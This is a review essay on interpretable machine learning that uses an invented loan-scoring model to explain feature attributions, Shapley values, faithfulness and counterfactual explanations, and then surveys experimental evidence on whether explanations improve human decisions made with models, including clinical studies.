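# Practical reasons for interpretable machine learning: accountability, safety, causality and transferability

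## What is interpretable machine learning, and why do people say it is needed?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of machine learning models whose workings people can understand. A model is more interpretable the better people can understand how it reaches its outputs. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) date the surge of research on the subject to 2017. By then lenders, courts and hospitals were already using predictive models in decisions about individual people, and many of those models were too complex for anyone to follow. Some writers prefer the name "explainable AI" and distinguish explaining from interpreting, but in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) find no agreement on how the two differ.

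A trained model is a rule for turning inputs into an output that a computer has fitted to examples. The programmer writes the rule in an ordinary program, but in supervised learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, the programmer supplies past cases with the right answers and a procedure that adjusts the numbers in the rule (its parameters) until the outputs come close to those answers. A lender might take 10,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not, fit a model on 8,000 of them and set the other 2,000 aside. The lender then scores the model by its accuracy on the 2,000 held-out loans, because a model could do well on the first 8,000 just by storing them. The lender normally splits the loans at random, so the held-out loans come from the same years and the same sort of borrower as the rest. A good score is therefore evidence that the model will predict well for similar borrowers,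 but much weaker evidence that it will do so for anybody else.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the function would end the secrecy but would do little to make a deep neural network understandable. Such a network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, each combining numbers from the layer before. Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can know every parameter of the network and still not understand it, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data.

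### A loan score that people can read

An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem by having a form simple enough for people to read directly. Take an invented points score with three inputs:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 40 × late payments

Income is in thousands a year, the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repayments, and late payments cover the past two years. The lender approves anyone with a score of 460 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and no late payments scores 500 + 80 − 135 − 0 = 445, so the lender refuses the loan.

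The explanation for the score of 445 depends on which score we compare it with. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and one late payment, and so scores 470. The refused applicant scored 25 points less, and each input's share of that gap is its weight times its difference from the average.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
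| Income | 40 | 50 | +2 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | 45 | 30 | −3 | −45 |
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | −40 | +40 |
| Total | | | | −25 |

The last column is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. Debt counted most against the applicant, and the clean payment record nearly offset it. The same formula also yields a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Here, lowering only the debt ratio from 45 to 40 would have been just enough for approval.

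The attributions here are exact, but they depend on the reference chosen for comparison. If more than half of all applicants have no late payments, the median number of late payments is zero, so a comparison with the median applicant gives a clean record no credit, even though the score is still 445. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference, so the choice of zero, mean or median can change the whole explanation.

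A model with a simple form can also be hard to interpret. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent: a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure is well understood (for a linear model, training provably reaches a unique solution). The loan score meets all three criteria. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be easier to understand. A weight can also mislead even when it is readable. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

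### When the inputs interact

Suppose the lender replaces the points score with a neural network, and a second applicant arrives with a low income, high debt and several late payments. The network gives the average applicant 470 and this one 340. By trying combinations of inputs, the lender finds that the low income takes off 20 points whatever the other inputs are. High debt alone takes off 30 and late payments alone take off 20, but the two together take off 110. The debt's share of that 110 is 30 if the lender counts it before the late payments and 90 if the lender counts it after them. No sum with one fixed term per input can reproduce this behaviour, so any list of three numbers simplifies the network.

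Shapley values settle the question by averaging. They come from cooperative game theory, as a way of sharing a team's winnings: line the players up in every possible order, note what each one adds on joining, and take the averages. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on this idea. Three inputs have six orders. Debt comes before late payments in three of them and after in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average of −30 and −90, which is −60. Late payments get −50 and income −20, and the three add up to the full gap of −130. For input *i* among *n* inputs the formula is

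$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all inputs, S is any group of them without *i*, and v(S) is the output to expect from someone about whom one knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. For the points score the formula gives back the numbers in the table, so long as the inputs are independent of one another.

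Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution as large or larger in every combination. Three inputs form eight groups and thirty form more than a billion, so practical versions reduce the computation by sampling the groups or fitting a weighted regression to some of them.

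The larger difficulty is v(S), because most models cannot run with an input missing. One can draw the missing values from applicants in general, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the inputs already known. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. The unused second input gets zero under the first method, but under the second it gets a share whenever it is correlated with the first input, because it then gives information about the output. Somebody checking whether a lender's model uses postcode could therefore get a zero or a non-zero answer about the same model, and both calculations would be correct.

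Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey attribution methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that most attributions describe associations rather than causes, so they do not show what would happen if a person's income or debt actually changed.

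Shapley values are a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Such explanations can leave out a lot. For example, the figures −60 and −50 do not show that the combination of debt and late payments caused most of the penalty. Mechanistic interpretability aims to uncover that kind of detail. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In the loan network, a researcher might find one unit that becomes active only when high debt and late payments occur together, switch it off, and see whether the extra 60 points of penalty disappear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require both steps in their definition. The work must examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening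 on them. *Mechanistic?* (2024) credits the researcher Chris Olah with coining the term for a series of posts that began in 2020, and finds that many later papers use it more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that classifies text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its classification is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would soon help users, because highlighted punctuation signals an error, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its decision. Evidence that an explanation helps people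 therefore doesn't establish that it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a simple-looking model gets no exemption: "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to check. And they want researchers to stop asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no. An explanation that compresses a complex model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The useful question is how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. (Rudin draws the harsher conclusion that high-stakes decisions should do without post-hoc explanation altogether.)

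Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how faithful an explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The observer sees the model's original answer with and without the explanation. This test catches explanations that are misleading about the model's behaviour on similar questions, but it would not catch one that predicts the behaviour well and misdescribes the inner computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that all current measures are proxies of this sort, that they rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

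### The reasons people give

Lipton observes that scoring a supervised model requires only its predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who also wants an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. He argues that this demand arises when a model's test performance doesn't reflect the real consequences of using it. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can write a numerical target only for productivity.

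He found five reasons in the literature. The first is trust, about which he is sceptical, because if trust means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test score is already enough. Trust makes more sense as knowing which cases the model gets wrong. A model that errs only where people would err too can be put in charge without making results worse, but one that errs on cases people find easy needs supervision, even if the two are equally accurate. The second reason is causality. Supervised training finds associations, and an association may come from a confounder, a common cause of two things that don't cause each other. People hope that interpreting a model will suggest causal hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment.

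Transferability concerns how well a model works in conditions that differ from its training data, including differences caused by using the model. Lipton's medical example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. His financial example is credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without becoming more likely to repay. He uses "informativeness" to mean helping a human decision-maker beyond providing the model's output. For example, a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper gets little from the name of one conference, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows.

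The fifth reason is fair and ethical decision-making. An accurate model can still discriminate by race, and a person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons that could be proved false. This reason also covers accountability, which is the duty to answer for a decision, give reasons for it and correct it if it was wrong, and liability, which is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Both concern the people who build and use the model as much as the model itself.

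Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey by stated goal for interpretability and found informativeness the most common, followed by transferability. Few papers named causality or trust, though several authors call trust the primary aim.

### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, state Lipton's diagnosis more exactly. They argue that interpretability is needed when people have stated the problem incompletely, leaving something that matters out of the objective or the tests. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. Similarly, a lender with few past loans can attach a margin of error to its predictions, and more loans will shrink the margin. But if the lender wants a fair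 score and cannot say exactly what fairness requires, no margin of error covers the omission, and more loans of the same kind will not fix it.

They describe five situations of this type. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot fully state what would count as knowledge. An engineer cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Somebody wants to rule out discrimination, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. A clinical system is designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two clear aims, such as privacy and accuracy, conflict, and nobody knows the exact trade-off between them.

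The argument also implies that explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it although it is imperfect. The examples are ad placement, mail sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. An error in collision avoidance can kill hundreds of people, so on this view high stakes alone do not create the need for explanation.

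Incompleteness makes a test score insufficient, but it does not follow that an explanation supplies what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations only one way to make such omissions visible. By Beisbart and Räz's account, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that each goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, so people should pursue the goals directly, for example by measuring fairness if they want a fair model. Beisbart and Räz answer that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and may also be valuable as a means to many ends, as money is. The comparison with money assumes that interpretability does help people achieve those ends, which is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues, writing about safety, regard the step from understanding a model to making it safer as largely untested.

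Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Explanations written by people serve as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what change to the input would alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model. This makes most sense once human studies have validated the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise matching the evaluation to the claim, since counting a model's rules does not show whether the model helps a doctor.

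Researchers have mostly not followed the advice. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and not every paper needs a human study. Even so, this very large literature offers little direct evidence on the benefits that usually motivate it.

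### From reasons to testable claims

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "transferability" for two ideas. Understanding a model may show the limits within which it works, and it may let people reuse what they have learned in another problem. These ideas need to be tested separately because one can hold without the other. If the lender opens branches in a second country, the loan model may predict badly there because incomes are so different, while its analysts' lesson that late payments matter more when debt is high still holds. Or the model may keep predicting well even though the analysts misread it.

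Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticize the field for relying on intuition instead of falsifiable hypotheses, which they say has sometimes led to illusory progress. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure when claims are used in debugging. The practical reasons for interpretability can meet a similar standard if we state them as follows.

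- People who see an explanation along with a model's output decide better than people who see the output alone. A controlled comparison that finds no gain, or a loss, counts against this.
- Those who must answer for a decision can justify and correct it better if they understand the model. The claim fails if records and test results serve them just as well.
- After a harm, understanding the model helps to settle who must pay. Disputes that turn on other facts are evidence against it.
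- Examining how a model works exposes mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The fair comparison is with a second team that has the same time and only the model's outputs.
- Relationships that people read off a model prove to be causal when somebody intervenes. Experiments can show that they are not.
- Interpretable models lose less accuracy than black boxes in new settings, or let people foresee the loss. External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or time that played no part in building it, can refute either version.
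- What people learn from a model stays true outside the data it came from. Other researchers can look for the same pattern in fresh data and fail to find it.

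## Do explanations help people make better decisions with a model?

Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people cases whose answers the researchers know, such as skin lesions that have had a biopsy. Some people decide alone, some see the model's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. Suppose the three groups get 70%, 78% and 79% of the cases right. The effect of the explanation is the one-point difference between the last two groups. The third group's nine-point lead over the first also includes the eight points gained from the advice alone.

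The model's own score is another benchmark. If the model gets 85% right by itself, the people with advice and an explanation have done better than people alone but worse than if they had copied the model. That may not matter where the law or ordinary prudence requires a person to decide. Still, the claim that people do better with the model is much weaker than the claim that the two together do better than either alone, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

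### What it takes to beat the model

In a yes-or-no task, a person with advice can only accept or reject it, and rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. Let *p* be how often the model is right, *a* how often the person accepts right advice, and *b* how often the person accepts wrong advice. The person decides correctly by accepting right advice, which happens in a share *pa* of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Therefore

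$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

The rate *b* measures overreliance, accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. The rate of underreliance, rejecting the advice when it is right, is 1 − *a*.

Suppose a loan officer has 100 applications and a model that is right about 80 of them. If the officer accepts 95% of the right advice, that makes 76 correct decisions. To beat the model's 80, the officer must also catch more than four of its 20 mistakes, so *b*, the share of wrong advice the officer accepts, must be below 0.8. The officer can therefore miss three-quarters of the model's errors and still do better than the model alone. But this threshold falls quickly if the model improves or the officer rejects more of its right advice.

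| How often the model is right | Highest *b* if the person accepts 95% of right advice | Highest *b* if the person accepts 85% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | just under 80% | just under 40% |
| 90% | just under 55% | cannot beat the model |
| 95% | just under 5% | cannot beat the model |

Rearranging the formula gives the general condition. The pair beats the model only if

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

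so with a model that is right 80% of the time, the person must reject wrong advice more than four times as readily as right advice. At 95% the ratio is 19. People who reject both at the same rate cannot beat any model that is right more than half the time.

An explanation can still raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Suppose the officer accepts 70% of all advice, right or wrong, and an explanation raises this to 80%. With *p* = 0.8, accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, though the officer is no more discerning and would have reached 80% by following the model every time. A gain in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that people understood anything, and one needs to know how *a* and *b* each changed.

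### The pooled experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the model alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points. On average, people with a model did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or the model alone, whichever was better.

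The result depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. The combination gained 0.46 over people alone where they beat the model, but lost 0.54 relative to the model where the model was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for several tasks and a model that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, four points below the model alone. On bird pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model. In the terms used above, skill at the task lowers *b* without lowering *a* too much.

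Explanations made no significant difference. This test is indirect, though, because it compares conditions with and without explanations across experiments on quite different tasks.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares people given a model's advice and an explanation with people given no help and with people given the advice alone. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks and all with different people in each condition. Another 82 articles were excluded because they had no suitable control group. People given advice and an explanation outperformed those with no help by a *g* of 0.52 (4,589 participants). They outperformed those given the advice alone by a *g* of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), which is less than one point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

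Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for faults such as not explaining clearly how people were assigned to groups or removing participants after assignment. The explanation's effect was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, which is indistinguishable from zero, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. We would expect this pattern if weak methods had produced part of the apparent benefit.

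The kind of explanation didn't matter much either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so they don't show whether inherently interpretable models would do better. They also measured only accuracy, and an explanation might save time or teach people something without changing their score in a short experiment.

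That last possibility is the basis of an objection to the whole literature. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined what participants had a chance to learn in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers were right. In the rest, people saw many explanations without finding out which kinds accompany mistakes.

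People who had explanations but no feedback did worse, by 0.31, than the better of the human alone and the model alone. People who had both did better than that benchmark by 0.30, although the interval for this estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how much to trust the model.

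The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The favourable estimate comes from 24 of the 370 results, and no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The benchmark is again the better of human and model, so the figures do not isolate what the explanation added to the advice. Feedback is also hard to provide in many real jobs. A lender has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

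### Experiments with doctors

Doctors are better test subjects than the online volunteers in many of these experiments because they know enough to disagree with a model for good reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists classify 16 skin images each as melanoma or harmless mole. The dermatologists first saw the model's diagnosis alone, and later saw it with an explanation that marked a region of the image and named a feature there that dermatologists use. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (P = 0.013).

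Each of the 16 images is worth 6.25 points, so the gain is about half an image per doctor. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A more serious problem is that everybody saw the explanations second, on the same images, so a second look could have produced some or all of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This deals with the worry that they remembered their earlier answers, but practice or extra care could still have helped them. A group that saw the images twice with plain advice would have shown whether the explanations themselves helped. Haag excluded designs like Chanda's for the same reason.

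As in Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting example, the explanation could be useful without being faithful. One output of the network gives the diagnosis and another identifies the features, so the features it shows may not have led to the diagnosis. But if the explanation identifies an irregular streak at the edge of a mole, a dermatologist can still look there and check whether the streak exists.

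Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided the order problem in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by randomly assigning 101 radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans, and typed in their own answers. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five gave no significant improvement over working alone.

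Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 63–80% with the list, and 25–31% with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning therefore did not reduce overreliance compared with the bare diagnosis. Acceptance of correct diagnoses rose, from 81–90% to 91–94%. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses at least as readily when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were checking it.

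GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when asked for a plain answer. If radiologists accept correct advice nine times in ten, that one extra right answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. They object that this restriction excludes the cases where support mattered most, which is fair, but those are also the cases where the groups received different advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

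In both experiments the model was mostly right. An older trial, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. It had 457 clinicians diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from these models. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. The heat maps therefore gave no clear protection when the model was biased, which is when people most want an explanation to warn them.

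Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that feature attributions were more often linked with clinicians' favourable impressions than with their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both, though Ud Din and colleagues call the methods used in this literature fragile.

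Surgeons do not seem to like heat maps very much. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons five additions to a model that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the picture that matter most to the model, got the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5. Maps of how certain the model was got the highest, 4.18. The study used mock-ups and did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that certainty maps improve surgery. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, showing a model's confidence had no more effect on performance than showing an explanation.

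### What is left for an explanation to add

The average gains are close to zero, but some experiments find sizeable ones. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to predict which experiments will. They treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve a particular decision.

Their running example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone is worth 0.5 either way. To see how the calculation works, suppose that half of all patients have a suspicious scan, that 70% of these are ill, and that 10% of the others are. A doctor who ignores the scans does best by never ordering a biopsy, and scores 0.5. An ideal doctor orders one for each suspicious scan and scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. The scan is therefore worth 0.1. In general,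 the value of the information *x* about a case is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr]-\max_d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d,s)\bigr]$$

where *d* is the decision, *s* is the true state of the patient and *u* is what the decision is worth in that state. The first term is the best average score for someone who uses the information perfectly, and the second is the best score for someone who has to treat every case alike.

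A program computes a heat map from the scan and the model's output, so the heat map adds no new information about the patient. Guo and colleagues prove that no explanation of this kind can raise the ideal doctor's score. Explanations can therefore help only if people fail to use all the information they already have. That is usually a safe assumption, but how much they miss varies. An explanation could add up to 0.07 to the score of a doctor who gets 0.53 alone, but only about 0.01 if the doctor already gets 0.59.

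Researchers can therefore check two things before they run an expensive experiment. First, they can estimate Δ to see whether telling cases apart matters for the decision. Second, they can collect decisions that people make without explanations, then estimate how much useful information those decisions miss and how much of it the explanation contains. They need the experiment only after that, to measure how people's actual performance changes. The estimates are not simple to make for images or long texts, because researchers have to group similar cases first, and people may know things about a case that aren't in the data.

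Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies in this way. In Lai and Tan's study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did this badly without explanations, which left plenty of room for improvement. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that wasn't already reflected in people's own decisions, and the effects ranged from −2 points to +1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. They also tried the method on a model audit, with a language model in place of the human.

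The hotel study also included heat maps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points, with an interval (3 to 10) that overlaps the one for genuine heat maps (7 to 13). Random highlighting gives no information about the review or the model's reasons, so most of the benefit in the more successful study may have nothing to do with explanation in the ordinary sense. Perhaps any highlighting makes people defer more to the model, which helps when they are barely better than chance by themselves.

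Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the model's recommendation. Guo and colleagues answer that this overlooks indirect benefits. For example, a general warning that a model is unreliable does not let a doctor verify its answer about a particular patient, but it may lead the doctor to rely on an examination whose results the model does not have. This seems right, though such a warning is closer to a test result than to an account of how the model reached its output. When an explanation is about one particular output, a person still needs some way to tell a good reason from a bad one.

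### Explanations that persuade

Language models can produce fluent arguments for almost anything, including their own mistakes. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of this with 320 people, who predicted either whether somebody earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied the predictions. Some participants saw only those, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The researchers used cases on which the model's prediction was the same in all three styles, so the groups differed in the explanation and not in the quality of the advice. (Spitzer and colleagues' main comparison lacks this safeguard.)

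Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.44), but people followed the model more often when it came with a narrative (P = 0.03). They did so whether the model was right or wrong, so both *a* and *b* in the formula rose. Because the model was right roughly 70% of the time, a five-point rise in both rates would add only two points to accuracy, which is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The result therefore does not rule out a small gain, but that gain would come from people following the model more often. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

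These participants also saw after every case whether their answer was correct, yet the explanations showed no benefit, which suggests that feedback alone is not enough to make explanations useful. However, Berger and colleagues say that feedback helps only when the task contains signals people can learn from, and 20 cases may be too few. A narrative written to justify whatever the model predicted may also contain no such signal, however many cases people see.

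### Asking people before they see the advice

A hospital that wants fewer errors can also use a model without showing its answers to the people making the decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared one such procedure with both explained and unexplained advice. A person and the model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the model's advice. This amounts to a majority vote of three in which the third vote is taken only when the first two differ.

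If all errors are independent, a person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *p*, the vote is right with probability

$$hp+h^2(1-p)+(1-h)\,p\,h$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where both people are right and the model is wrong, and where the model and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. With *h* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.8, the result is 0.826, slightly better than the model alone. At the same *p*, the vote beats the model only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time. When they are close to guessing, the vote is less accurate than the model alone.

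Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to more than 41,000 existing judgements in 10 datasets, which included medical images, fake news and predictions of rearrest. It beat ordinary advice in all 10, by 4.45 points overall. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the advice came with explanations. The procedure did better than explained advice in 11 of these, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three in which it did worse came from Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. In an earlier experiment with dermatologists, adding explanations to plain advice made no difference, while the procedure added three points.

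The independent procedure did better overall because people who saw the model's advice often kept their own first answer when the model disagreed. When the model was right and contradicted them, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who had not seen the advice sided with the model in 71% of such cases. The independent procedure was worse at stopping the model's mistakes. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, but tiebreakers voted against it only 47% of the time, because people and models tend to find the same cases hard. Since the model was right in 77% of all cases, the gains outweighed the losses. The independent procedure could do worse overall with a less accurate model, or in a setting where missing one of the model's errors has very serious consequences.

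Berger and colleagues assembled these votes from recorded answers, so nobody has yet seen how staff would behave if they worked this way every day. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A fair comparison would give the same extra staff time to people who use explanations, perhaps for a second opinion when they disagree with the model.

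## Does holding a decision-maker to account require an explanation of the model?

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant who scored 445 and tells her nothing else. She may want to contest the refusal, correct a mistake in her file, or plan what to change before she applies again, and each of these requires some idea of why she was refused. People who are refused a job or parole are in the same position. The argument for interpretability is that a black box gives no reasons, so a lender that relies on one has none to give her and cannot answer for its decision.

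A critic of this argument could say that the applicant needs something other than an account of the model, that the lender can get reasons out of a black box without understanding it, or that people can answer perfectly well for decisions whose real origins nobody knows.

The applicant's three purposes also call for different information. To correct a mistake, she mainly needs to see her file. Her debt ratio of 45% means the lender thinks she repays 18,000 a year out of an income of 40,000. If she actually repays 16,000, she can point this out without knowing anything about the model, though she would like to know whether the error affected the decision. To plan, she needs to know what the model would do if her circumstances changed. To contest the rule itself, for example by arguing that it gives debt too much weight, she needs to know the rule and how the lender can justify it.

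### A counterfactual for the refused loan

A counterfactual explanation is most obviously useful for planning. The applicant is 15 points short of the 460 she needs. A debt ratio of 40 would have been enough, as would an income of 47,500 with the same ratio, or a mixture such as an income of 43,000 and a ratio of 42. In general, the lender has to find altered inputs *x′* that are as close as possible to the real inputs *x* and bring the score *f* up to the threshold:

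$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\,d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 460$$

Somebody has to choose the distance *d*, because the score doesn't determine whether a change of five points in debt ratio is bigger than a change of 7,500 in income. As a share of her present figures, the change in debt is smaller (11% against 19%). But suppose that applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000 and their debt ratios have one of 8 points. Measured in standard deviations, "the smallest change" is then the increase in income (0.5 against 0.63).

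The lender doesn't need to understand its model to do any of this. It can feed altered applications into a neural network and see which ones pass. The search may miss a smaller change that would also work, but any change it finds does work on the model, because the lender has tested it. The claim that nobody can give reasons for a black box's decisions is therefore too strong.

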